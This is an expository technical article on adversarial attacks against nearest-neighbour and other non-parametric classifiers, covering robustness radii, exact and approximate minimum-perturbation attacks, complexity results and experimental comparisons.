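# Adversarial Robustness of Nearest-Neighbour and Other Non-Parametric Classifiers

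## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and what it means to attack them

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), one of the oldest machine learning methods, in 1951. It stores labelled examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. It needs no training beyond storing the examples. Statisticians call it non-parametric because it predicts from nearby stored data and has no fixed set of fitted parameters.

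Like neural networks, k-NN is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives them a different label. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004 and against image-recognising neural networks in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Most work since then has concerned neural networks. The smaller literature on k-NN and related methods covers how small a successful change can be, how to prove that no smaller change would succeed, and which versions of the method are most robust.

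A two-dimensional example shows most of the idea. The stored examples can be drawn as red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, and the new input as a pencil mark. The classifier finds the three dots closest to the mark and predicts the majority colour, so two red and one blue give red. Moving the mark can change which dots are closest, and the prediction becomes blue once two of the three are blue. An attacker looks for the shortest move that changes the prediction.

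Real inputs have more coordinates, but the rule is the same. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, write the rule for two labels, 0 and 1, as follows. Let Y⁽¹⁾, …, Y⁽ᵏ⁾ be the labels of the k stored examples closest to x. The classifier outputs 1 if Y⁽¹⁾ + … + Y⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ k/2, and 0 otherwise. An odd k rules out ties.

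### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. If the attacker adds δ = (δ₁, δ₂, …) to an input, three measures of its size are in common use:

- the ℓ₂ norm, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), which is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance;
- the ℓ₁ norm, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …, the total change over all coordinates;
- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single |δᵢ|.

A change of (3, −4) has size 5 in ℓ₂, 7 in ℓ₁ and 4 in ℓ∞. For an image, an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, while an ℓ₁ limit permits large changes to a few pixels or tiny changes to many. The points the attacker can reach form a disc in ℓ₂, a diamond in ℓ₁ and a square in ℓ∞, or the higher-dimensional versions of these shapes.

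Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that in general no single decision boundary is the most robust in every norm. In their example, the two classes lie on concentric spheres. Against ℓ₂ changes, the best boundary is the sphere halfway between them. Against ℓ∞ changes, the best boundary has a different shape, and parts of it lie close to the inner sphere, at a distance that shrinks like 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. With radii 1 and 2 and 784 dimensions, their formula gives a straight-line distance of about 0.06 between the inner sphere and a point on that boundary, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm. The norm that limits the attacker can also differ from the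 distance the classifier uses to find neighbours. For example, a Euclidean k-NN can be tested against ℓ∞ changes.

### Voronoi cells and the missing gradient

For k = 1 the geometry has a classical description. The Voronoi cell of a stored example v is the set of points at least as close to v as to any other stored example:

Vor(v) = {x : ‖x − v‖ ≤ ‖x − u‖ for every other stored example u}.

The cells tile the whole space, one per example. Under Euclidean distance, each cell is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. A point x lies in the cell of example v when ‖x − v‖ ≤ ‖x − u‖ for every other example u. After squaring both sides, the ‖x‖² terms cancel, leaving a linear inequality in x. Each u therefore restricts the cell to a half-space bounded by the perpendicular bisector between u and v.

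Everywhere inside a cell the nearest example is the same, so the 1-NN prediction is the same too. It can change only at a wall between two cells, and only if the examples on either side carry different labels. The decision boundary is the union of those walls. (For larger k, cells of order k, whose points share the same k nearest examples, play this part.)

This makes the classifier a step function, flat inside each cell with a jump at some of the walls. Most attacks on neural networks use gradients to find the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest, then move the input that way. Inside a cell the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction, and at a jump it does not exist. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin, 2020) notes that most existing attacks therefore do not apply directly to k-NN.

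The flat output hinders the attacker's search but does not protect the input, because a decision boundary may still be very close. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, got around this by attacking a smooth substitute. The substitute averages the labels of all stored examples z, instead of using only the nearest one, with weights proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²), so that close examples dominate and the output has a gradient. Inputs built against the substitute also fooled the real 1-NN classifier. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, point out that attacks on continuous approximations miss the smallest successful change. A failed gradient attack on k-NN is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

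### What the attacker may do

The attacks considered here happen after training. The attacker can change a legitimate input by at most r, but cannot alter the stored examples or their labels. NIST calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training data. Poisoning is also a concern for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because they predict directly from their training data, but it is a separate problem with its own literature.

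Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which for k-NN means the stored examples, the distance and k. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, which may include the vote count as well as the winning label. One common black-box method is to train a substitute classifier on the answers, attack the substitute, and try the resulting inputs on the real classifier. In the experiments of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, such attacks did less damage to nearest-neighbour classifiers than white-box attacks did.

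White-box access is a strong assumption. NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is that a test against the worst case shows how vulnerable a system is whoever the attacker is. The limit r is a stronger idealisation. In a case study NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than solving an optimisation problem. Such edits can change many pixels by a large amount, so a guarantee against small changes in some norm may not cover them.

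### Robustness radius and astuteness

The basic quantity for a single input is its robustness radius, the distance to the closest point that the classifier f labels differently:

ρ(f, x) = inf {‖x − x′‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x)}.

Suppose a 1-NN classifier stores a red example at (0, 0) and a blue one at (4, 4), and the input is (1, 1). The boundary between the two cells is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. Adding 1 to each coordinate moves the input to the boundary at (2, 2). No smaller change reaches it in ℓ₂ or ℓ∞, so the robustness radius is √2 ≈ 1.41 in ℓ₂ and 1 in ℓ∞. In ℓ₁ the radius is 2, and the attacker can make the whole change to one coordinate or divide it between the two.

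A successful attack at distance 1.5 proves that the radius is at most 1.5. Since a failed attack proves nothing, showing that the radius is at least some value requires an argument that covers every possible change. Wang, Liu and colleagues, among others, call this verification.

A large robustness radius does not by itself make a classifier useful. A constant classifier gives every input the same label, such as red, so no change to an input alters its output. Its radius is infinite everywhere, yet it has learned nothing. Requiring a minimum radius at every point of the space does not solve the problem. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri observe that only a constant classifier meets this requirement, because any rule that uses two labels has a boundary, and the points beside it have a radius near zero. k-NN becomes a constant classifier when k equals the number of stored examples, because the whole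 data set then votes on every input and the output is always the majority label.

Two changes to the definition repair it. It counts only inputs that the data distribution actually produces, and it demands the right label as well as a stable one. The result is astuteness at radius r, also called robust accuracy:

A_r(f) = Pr [f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r],

where (x, y) is a random example with its true label. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and for 150 of those 950 a change of size r or less flips the label. Its accuracy is 95% and its astuteness 80%. Astuteness at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as r grows. The constant classifier now gets the score it deserves, the share of the data that happens to carry its one label. Statisticians often work with the complement: the worst-case adversarial risk in Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026),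 in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, is 1 − A_r(f).

Astuteness is harder to measure than accuracy because it requires a proven lower bound on the robustness radius of each test input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had no general way to get such bounds in 2018, so they recorded how often standard attacks failed. These failure rates overstate astuteness by an unknown amount, since a better attack might have succeeded.

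### The best classifier when nobody attacks

Even without an attacker, perfect accuracy may be out of reach. One of the data sets in the experiments of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri asks whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, is older than 10.5 years, given seven physical measurements. Animals of different ages can have much the same measurements. The label probability

η(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x)

records this overlap. If η(x) = 0.7, then 70% of the animals with measurements x are older than the cut-off. The best available guess is "older", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

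The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. No classifier has higher accuracy on the same distribution. In practice nobody knows η, but k-NN can be understood as estimating η(x) by the share of positive labels among the k neighbours of x. Classical theory shows that as the number n of examples grows, the accuracy of k-NN approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy, provided that k also grows without limit but k/n shrinks to zero. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that even 1-NN, in the limit, errs at most twice as often as the Bayes-optimal classifier.

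Two other methods estimate η from nearby labels. A kernel classifier takes a vote over all stored examples, weighting each by its distance from the input. The weight normally shrinks with distance, and a setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly it shrinks and so how local the vote is.

A histogram classifier divides the space into cubes and gives every input the majority label of the examples in its cube. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) uses a version that starts from one large cube and keeps splitting any cube that holds too many examples. These two methods and k-NN are all weight functions. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) describes weight functions as weighted votes whose weights may depend on the positions of the stored examples but not on their labels.

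All the classical guarantees concern accuracy, but the most accurate classifier can be fragile. In an extreme example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2020 paper, η swings above and below one half so rapidly that every point is within distance r of a point to which the Bayes-optimal classifier gives the other label. That classifier therefore has astuteness zero at radius r, while a constant classifier has astuteness one half. Under attack, the right ideal is instead the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest astuteness the distribution allows.

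### Three possible sources of fragility

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri distinguish three reasons a classifier may be easy to fool, by analogy with the way ordinary prediction error is split into bias and variance.

A classifier may lack robustness because of the data distribution. If inputs with different labels lie close together, some correctly classified inputs must be near a decision boundary, however much training data there is. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri measure this effect by the share of inputs whose robustness radius is at least r in the limit of infinite training data. They call this share distributional robustness, and it corresponds to bias.

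Too few samples can also cause fragility. A method that would be robust with unlimited data may produce a ragged boundary from a thousand examples, because the locations of the stored points and which of them have unusual labels depend on chance. This corresponds to variance, and theorists account for it with bounds that hold with high probability for a training set of a given size.

The remaining factor is the algorithm. Two algorithms can learn from the same examples and reach similar accuracy but differ in how close their decision boundaries are to the data.

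The division between these sources is not clean, because the limit that defines distributional robustness depends on the learning rule as well as on the distribution. Two ways of choosing k can therefore have different limits on the same data. Researchers also disagree about which source matters most. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) thought it implausible that different classes lie very close together in real data, and concluded that for non-parametric methods the training algorithms are mostly responsible for the lack of robustness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including Chaudhuri, wrote in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2020) that one cannot hope for well-separated classes in most real data sets, and built a defence that deletes training examples until the classes are apart. They may differ partly because the first judgement is about the underlying distribution and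 the second is about finite training sets, where a few odd labels are enough to put opposite classes side by side.

With k-NN, researchers can test these explanations one at a time. A trained neural network depends on its data, architecture, random starting point and the course of its optimisation, and it is hard to vary one of these while holding the others fixed. A k-NN prediction depends only on the stored examples, the distance and k, so a researcher can add data without changing the rule, or change only k. On an artificial distribution η is known exactly, so the researcher can also compare the result with the Bayes-optimal classifier. Robustness can also be measured more reliably. Finding the smallest successful change to an input is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which means that no efficient general method is known. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that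 for 1-NN it can be found in polynomial time, so the measured robustness radius reflects the classifier rather than the strength of the attack.

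## Computing the smallest successful perturbation exactly

To find the smallest change that fools a 1-NN classifier, an attacker can solve one geometric problem for each stored example with a different label and keep the shortest solution. This method, used by Wang, Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, gives the exact robustness radius.

Suppose the classifier labels the input x red, and let v be one of the stored blue examples. The attacker looks for the shortest change δ that brings the input at least as close to v as to every red example u:

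‖x + δ − v‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − u‖² for every red u.

As with the walls of a Voronoi cell, each of these conditions reduces to a linear inequality:

2δ · (v − u) ≥ ‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖².

The list leaves out the other blue examples. If one of them is closer to the changed input than v is, the prediction is still blue and the attack still succeeds.

An ℓ₂ attacker minimises δ₁² + δ₂² + … subject to these inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, meaning that the objective is bowl-shaped and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also a global one. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1980 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time. The attacker solves one program for every blue example and takes the shortest δ.

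No smaller change can succeed. Any successful change moves the input to a point whose nearest example is some blue example v. The change therefore satisfies all of v's inequalities and is at least as long as the solution of v's program.

The solution lies on a wall, where a red and a blue example are equally close, so the label there depends on how the classifier breaks ties. If ties go to red, the attacker must move slightly past the wall. The robustness radius is the same under either tie-breaking rule because it is defined as an infimum.

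An ℓ∞ attacker faces the same inequalities but minimises a single number t, subject to −t ≤ δⱼ ≤ t for every coordinate j. The objective and constraints are now all linear, so this is a linear program with d + 1 variables for inputs with d coordinates. The ℓ₁ version gives each coordinate its own bound tⱼ and minimises the sum of these bounds, using 2d variables. An MNIST image therefore requires 785 variables in ℓ∞ and 1,568 in ℓ₁.

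### A worked example

Let the input be (0, 0). The classifier stores two positive examples, (0, 1) and (1, −1), and one negative example, (4, 1). The nearest example is (0, 1), so the prediction is positive. There is only one negative example, so there is only one program to solve, and its inequalities are

- δ₁ ≥ 2, from comparing (4, 1) with (0, 1);
- 6δ₁ + 4δ₂ ≥ 15, from comparing (4, 1) with (1, −1).

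The closest point to the origin on the first wall is (2, 0). It violates the second inequality, because 6 × 2 is only 12, and the classifier still predicts positive there because (1, −1) is nearest. The closest point on the second wall is about (1.73, 1.15), which violates the first inequality. Neither point satisfies both inequalities, so the ℓ₂ optimum must lie on both walls, at the corner (2, 0.75). All three stored examples are equally far from this corner.

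| Attacker's norm | A closest point on the boundary | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | (2, 0.75) | √4.5625 ≈ 2.136 |
| ℓ∞ | (2, 0.75) | 2 |
| ℓ₁ | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |

In ℓ∞, every point (2, δ₂) with δ₂ between 0.75 and 2 has the same norm as the corner, so the corner is one of many solutions. In ℓ₁, the corner has norm 2.75, and changing only the first coordinate gives a smaller successful perturbation.

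Simpler methods miss the ℓ₂ optimum of 2.136. For example, moving straight from the input towards (4, 1) changes the prediction only after a distance of 2.209. The gap can be much larger. Take an input at (0, 0), a positive example at (10, 0) and a negative one at (10, 1). The boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.5, so a vertical move reaches it after 0.5, but a straight move towards the negative example reaches it only after 5.02. Other researchers had stated that the smallest change always lies on a line between the input and a stored example. Wang and colleagues disproved this and showed that the ratio of the straight-line distance to the smallest distance has no upper limit.

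Projecting the input onto single bisectors fails when the optimum lies at an intersection of bisectors, as it does in the worked example, where two meet. In high dimensions the optimum can lie at the intersection of dozens, and a cell may have exponentially many such corners. According to Wang and colleagues, computing the full Voronoi diagram of n points takes time of order n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉, and for d = 784 the exponent is 392. The quadratic program avoids this computation because it uses only the bisectors that bound a cell, of which there are at most n − 1, and doesn't list the corners.

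### Making the search fast

The exact computation can be slow even though it runs in polynomial time. For an MNIST test image, about 54,000 stored examples have other labels, and each requires its own program with thousands of inequalities. Wang and colleagues found that a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for a single program with 6,000 examples. They made the exact computation practical in two ways.

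Their solver works on the dual of each program. It assigns every red example u a multiplier λᵤ ≥ 0 and builds the change as a weighted sum, δ = Σ λᵤ(v − u). A multiplier is positive only if the solution touches the corresponding wall. In the worked example both are positive, and 0.219 × (4, 0) + 0.375 × (3, 2) gives (2, 0.75) up to rounding. On MNIST an average of only 50 multipliers out of about 7,600 were positive, so the solver starts with all of them at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one whose change is expected to make the most progress. The solver was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers in a test on a tenth of the training data.

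The second saving is to skip most of the programs. To get closer to v than to u, the input must at least reach the bisector between them, at distance

(‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / (2‖v − u‖).

If this distance exceeds the length of an attack already found, v cannot give a shorter one, so its program can be skipped. In the worked example the two bisectors are 2 and 2.08 away, so an earlier attack of length 1.9 would have made the program unnecessary. (The same distances give quick lower bounds on the robustness radius, covered in a later section.) Wang and colleagues processed the closest opposing examples first to find a short attack early. On average they solved 2.53 of the 54,000 programs per image, which took 8.3 seconds. Without the sorting they solved 25.49, which took 36.7 seconds.

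### The general form and order-k cells

Yang and colleagues showed that the method also works for regions other than Voronoi cells. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the input space splits into s convex regions, each bounded by at most m flat walls, and the prediction is constant inside every region. 1-NN is (n, n − 1)-decomposable, and decision trees also fit the definition. The region-based attack finds the point closest to the input in every region with a different label and returns the closest of these points.

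They prove that this attack is optimal for any such classifier when the attacker's norm is ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞, and that its running time is s times a polynomial in m and d. It is optimal because the regions cover the whole space, so the closest point with a different label lies in one of them, and the attack searches them all. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker searches only the regions with that label, which is usually faster.

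For k-NN with k above 1, the regions are the order-k cells. The cell of a set U of k stored examples contains the points that are closer to every member of U than to any example outside U. The bisector between each member of U and each of the n − k examples outside U gives one inequality, so k(n − k) inequalities describe the cell.

The walls of each cell remain manageable, but the number of cells grows very quickly. These are the figures for only 100 stored examples:

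| k | Candidate regions | Inequalities per region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 291 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 475 |
| 9 | about 1.9 trillion | 819 |

If the two classes are equally large, half of the candidate regions have the wrong label. If each program takes a hundredth of a second, an exact attack on one input would take about 13 minutes for k = 3 and more than four days for k = 5. With all 60,000 MNIST training images, there are about 36 trillion candidate regions for k = 3.

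A better formulation helps only a little. For k = 3, Wang and colleagues choose two wrong-label examples and one right-label example, and require the changed input to be closer to both wrong-label examples than to any right-label example except the chosen one. With 50 examples per class, this gives 61,250 programs of 98 inequalities each, instead of 80,850 programs of 291 each. The number of programs still grows with the cube of n.

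Many candidate regions can be empty. If 100 examples lie on a line, the three closest to any point on that line are always consecutive, so only 98 of the 161,700 possible sets of three can vote together. Yang and colleagues left open whether a provably optimal algorithm could avoid searching empty regions. In high dimensions, however, there may be no empty regions. If all stored examples are equally far from one another, for instance, every set of k examples is the nearest set to its own average.

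### How hard the problem is for larger k

Researchers who want to explain classifiers also look for the smallest change that alters a decision, and they call the changed input a counterfactual explanation. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) studied how hard this change is to find. They considered the problem of deciding, with two labels and an odd k, whether some point within a given distance of the input receives the other label.

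For Euclidean distance and fixed k, they proved that the answer can be computed in time n^O(k), which is polynomial. Yang and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion. However, the exponent grows with k, so the bound worsens quickly as k increases. A better algorithm would run in time f(k) · n^c, where c does not depend on k. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable.

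Barceló and colleagues gave evidence that no such algorithm exists by proving the problem W[1]-hard in k. W[1] is an analogue of NP for problems with a parameter. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to each other, of size q in a graph, where q is the parameter.

Their proof turns a graph into a data set:

1. Each node becomes a positive example at the same distance α from the origin. Two examples are exactly α apart if their nodes are connected, and slightly further apart if not.
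2. The input is at the origin, along with q negative examples. (The full proof spreads these out by tiny amounts so that no two coincide.)
3. The classifier uses 2q − 1 neighbours. To change its prediction, the input must move until q positive examples are at least as close as the negative ones.
4. If q nodes form a clique, their examples and the origin are all α apart. They are the corners of a regular simplex, the general form of an equilateral triangle, and moving to its centre is enough. The centre is α√(q / (2(q + 1))) from the origin.
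5. If there is no clique, any q positive examples include a pair that is further apart, and the required move is strictly longer.

An exact attack can measure this difference and so decide whether the graph contains a clique. Since finding cliques is NP-complete when q is not fixed, the attack problem is also NP-complete when k is part of the input.

The construction needs more than n² dimensions for a graph of n nodes, and the hardness result depends on this high dimension. The bisectors between all pairs of m stored examples divide d-dimensional space into at most about m^(2d) pieces, and the order of the examples by distance is constant within each piece. An exact search in two or three dimensions therefore takes polynomial time, however large k is.

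### What the refuted exponential time hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, the exponential time hypothesis gave a more precise reason to expect that the exponent must grow with k. This was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Lance Fortnow recalls in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the hypothesis implied that no algorithm finds a clique of size q in time f(q) · n^o(q), so the exponent would have to grow in proportion to q.

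The proof by Barceló and colleagues turns a clique of size q into a vote among 2q − 1 neighbours, so the same limit would have applied to attacks on k-NN, and trying every set of neighbours would have been close to the best possible method.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) time, which is below 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0 once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with a formal proof in Lean.

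The hardness theorems for k-NN do not depend on the hypothesis, so the attack problem is still W[1]-hard in k and NP-complete when k is part of the input. The new 3-SAT algorithms take far longer than polynomial time, so they do not make NP-complete problems easy.

The refutation weakens the step from "W[1]-hard" to "no fixed-parameter algorithm exists". This step assumes that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable. That assumption is a conjecture, and one of the main reasons to believe it was that the exponential time hypothesis implies it. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster one for cliques, so the refutation does not show that a fast exact attack exists for large k, but it makes it less safe to assume that one is impossible.

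### The distance used for voting and the norm that limits the attacker

All the polynomial-time results above require a classifier that finds its neighbours by Euclidean distance. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete under ℓ₁ distance, even for k = 1 with a single stored example in each class. Under Euclidean distance, the same two-example problem has one flat boundary and a one-line formula for the answer.

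The difference comes from the shape of the bisector. In ℓ₁, the points equally far from (0, 0) and (2, 1) form a line with two bends. It is vertical at x₁ = 1.5 up to x₂ = 0, slants to x₁ = 0.5 at x₂ = 1, and is vertical again above that. The regions on either side are not convex. In d dimensions, each coordinate can lie below, between or above the two stored values, so the bisector can have up to 3^d pieces.

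The hardness proof uses these bends to encode a knapsack problem, which requires choosing items of enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each coordinate is an item. Moving a coordinate brings no benefit until it has covered nearly the whole distance to the stored positive value, and moving it further brings no more. The attacker must therefore choose which coordinates to move all the way, and each such move uses up an amount of a fixed total equal to the item's weight. Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers involved are very large, and dynamic programming handles small whole numbers well. The two-example result is therefore weaker evidence about data such as 8-bit pixel values than its wording suggests.

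Barceló and colleagues also proved NP-completeness for inputs made of zeros and ones, where the Hamming distance counts the coordinates that differ. The proof relies on many stored examples but not on large numbers. Between vectors of zeros and ones, the Hamming distance equals the squared Euclidean distance, so both choose the same neighbours and the bisectors are flat. The problem is still hard because the changed input must also consist of zeros and ones, and the closest point of a region usually does not.

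The ℓ₁ result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which covers ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ attackers, because the two results use ℓ₁ for different purposes. Yang and colleagues build the cells from Euclidean distances and use the other norms only to measure the attacker's change. The cells therefore keep their flat walls, and a linear program can find the closest point. Barceló and colleagues use the same distance to build the cells and to measure the change.

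| Distance used for voting | Attacker's norm | Exact attack for fixed k |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₂ | Polynomial, by quadratic programs |
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ | Polynomial, by linear programs |
| ℓ₁ | ℓ₁ | NP-complete, even for k = 1 |
| Hamming, on zeros and ones | Hamming | NP-complete, even for k = 1 |

Barceló and colleagues did not settle the case of ℓₚ for p above 2, so they left open whether ℓ₂ is the only distance in this family that makes the problem tractable. For k ≥ 3, the Euclidean problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of labels is fixed, but it is unknown whether this holds when the number of labels can grow.

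NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and general-purpose solvers often do much better on particular data. Barceló and colleagues tested this for k = 1 on a 2020 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. Using random data with inputs of zeros and ones, they compared a quadratic program restricted to whole-number variables with a translation of the problem into logical constraints for a SAT solver, one for every pair of a positive and a negative example. The integer program scaled considerably better, but its solver used eight processor threads and the SAT solver used only one.

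They report that even the NP-hard cases took less than two minutes with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples. They are more cautious when discussing the experiments, where they mention up to a thousand examples, a small fraction of the MNIST training set. The closest counterfactual to one handwritten 4, from MNIST images reduced to black and white, differed from it in 13 of 784 pixels and was classified as a 9. They ran no experiments for k = 3 or above, where even the Euclidean search must handle a growing number of order-k cells.

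## Approximate attacks for larger k and larger data sets

Exact attacks become impractical as k grows, so researchers use approximate attacks, which examine only some of the possible changes. When such an attack succeeds, the length of the change it finds is an upper bound on the robustness radius, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for attacks on neural networks. A stronger attack finds a shorter change and so gives a tighter bound.

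### Moving straight towards the other class

The direct attack picks the stored example x′ that is closest to the input x among those with a different label. It then moves x straight towards x′ by the permitted distance r:

x_adv = x + r (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri print this formula with x − x′ in the numerator, which reverses the sign and moves the input away from x′. In the previous section's worked example, the reversed formula would move the input from (0, 0) towards (−4, −1), and the prediction would stay positive however far the input moved.

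With the correct sign, the input moves through the points (4t, t) towards the negative example at (4, 1). It crosses the bisector between (4, 1) and (0, 1) at t = 0.5, and the one between (4, 1) and (1, −1) at t = 15/28 ≈ 0.536. The prediction changes at the second crossing, at the distance of 2.209 given earlier, about 3% more than the exact minimum of 2.136.

The attack needs only one pass over the stored examples to find x′ and a few more predictions to find where on the line the label changes. For 1-NN it always succeeds if r is large enough, because x′ has a different label. For larger k, Yang and colleagues aim at the centre of the k nearest examples with other labels. This can fail all the way to the target, because those examples may form a ring around many examples with the original label.

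### Attacking a smooth substitute

The kernel substitute is the smooth weighted average introduced earlier, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri add a constant c, so that each stored example z has a weight proportional to exp(−‖x − z‖²/c). When c is small, the nearest example dominates, so the substitute imitates 1-NN closely but is almost flat away from the boundary. Increasing c makes the gradient more useful but the boundary less accurate. They tuned c to make the attack as effective as possible, and settled on 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for the abalone data.

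An attacker can then use any standard gradient attack. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and changes every coordinate by the same amount in the direction that raises the error. Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and moves the input back within the permitted distance whenever a step exceeds it.

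The substitute's boundary differs from the real one even in the worked example. At the closest point on the real boundary, (2, 0.75), all three stored examples are equally far away. The substitute counts both positive examples against the one negative example, which 1-NN does not do, so the substitute gives the negative label a probability of one third for any value of c. An attacker who relies on the substitute therefore moves further than necessary. In the experiments of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, the direct attack reduced accuracy more than the kernel substitute did.

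In black-box attacks, where the attacker trains a substitute model on the classifier's predictions, a kernel classifier was a better substitute than a neural network. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri expected this because a kernel classifier's structure resembles that of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Searching for the boundary with queries alone

A black-box attacker can also attack without a substitute model. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, which Minhao Cheng and colleagues published in 2019. For each direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance the input must move in that direction before its label changes. The attacker finds g(θ) by moving the input outwards until the label changes, then using binary search to locate the change. The attacker then makes small random changes to θ, uses the resulting changes in g to estimate its gradient, and adjusts θ to reduce the distance.

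In the worked example, g is 2.209 in the direction of (4, 1), where the direct attack stops. Turning the direction slightly upwards, to (2, 0.75), reduces g to 2.136.

The method needs only predicted labels, so it works on any classifier, but each value of g takes several queries to compute, and each change of direction requires several values of g. The method can also miss small regions. If a small blue region lies among red ones, g drops suddenly in the few directions that hit it, and the values of g in nearby directions don't indicate that it exists.

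### Solving only the nearby regions

The exact region-based attack spends most of its time on regions far from the input. The approximate version of Yang and colleagues examines only a fixed number s′ of regions, in four steps:

1. Find the s′ stored examples closest to the input that have a different label.
2. Find the region that contains each of them. For k-NN, this is the order-k cell of the example's own k nearest stored examples, including itself.
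3. Find the point of each region that is closest to the input, by linear or quadratic programming.
4. Return the closest of these points.

They found that s′ = 50 was enough for a good attack. For telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 with 13,007 training images, attacking 3-NN then means solving at most 50 programs, instead of one for each of about 367 billion candidate regions.

Yang and colleagues argue that every point the attack returns must have a different label from the original input, because each region contains a training example with a different label. This is true for k = 1 but not for larger k. For example, a blue example whose two nearest neighbours are red lies in a region that 3-NN labels red. The attacker must therefore take the vote for each region and discard the regions that keep the original label.

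Checking the candidates prevents false successes, but the attack can still miss real ones. Suppose a 3-NN classifier stores five examples on a line, with red ones at 0, 5 and 14 and blue ones at 4 and 12, and the input is at 2. The three nearest examples are at 0, 4 and 5, so the prediction is red. The classifier also predicts red at both blue examples, because two of the three examples nearest to each are red, so the attack finds no adversarial example. But between 6 and 9 the three nearest examples are at 4, 5 and 12, so the prediction is blue, and moving the input by slightly more than 4 is enough to change it.

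The attack misses this region because no stored example lies inside it. With n stored examples, at most n regions can contain a stored example, while the number of candidate regions grows roughly like nᵏ. Raising s′ cannot make the attack search all of them, because it can start only from opposite-label examples, and there are too few of these.

### How these attacks compare

Yang and colleagues ran all of these attacks on nine two-class data sets. They measured changes in ℓ∞ and averaged the distances over 100 test inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. For the image data, they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the pixels with the 25 combinations along which the images vary most. A distance of 0.07 on MNIST is therefore measured in these 25 coordinates, not in pixel brightness.

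The table gives the mean distance each attack needed, with the number of features in brackets. Lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Data set | 1-NN: direct | 1-NN: black-box | 1-NN: kernel | 1-NN: exact | 3-NN: direct | 3-NN: black-box | 3-NN: kernel | 3-NN: approximate region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit (14) | 0.442 | 0.336 | 0.379 | 0.151 | 0.719 | 0.391 | 0.464 | 0.278 |
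| Cancer (10) | 0.223 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 0.137 | 0.329 | 0.376 | 0.394 | 0.204 |
| Covtype, forest cover (54) | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.246 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.259 | 0.280 | 0.108 |
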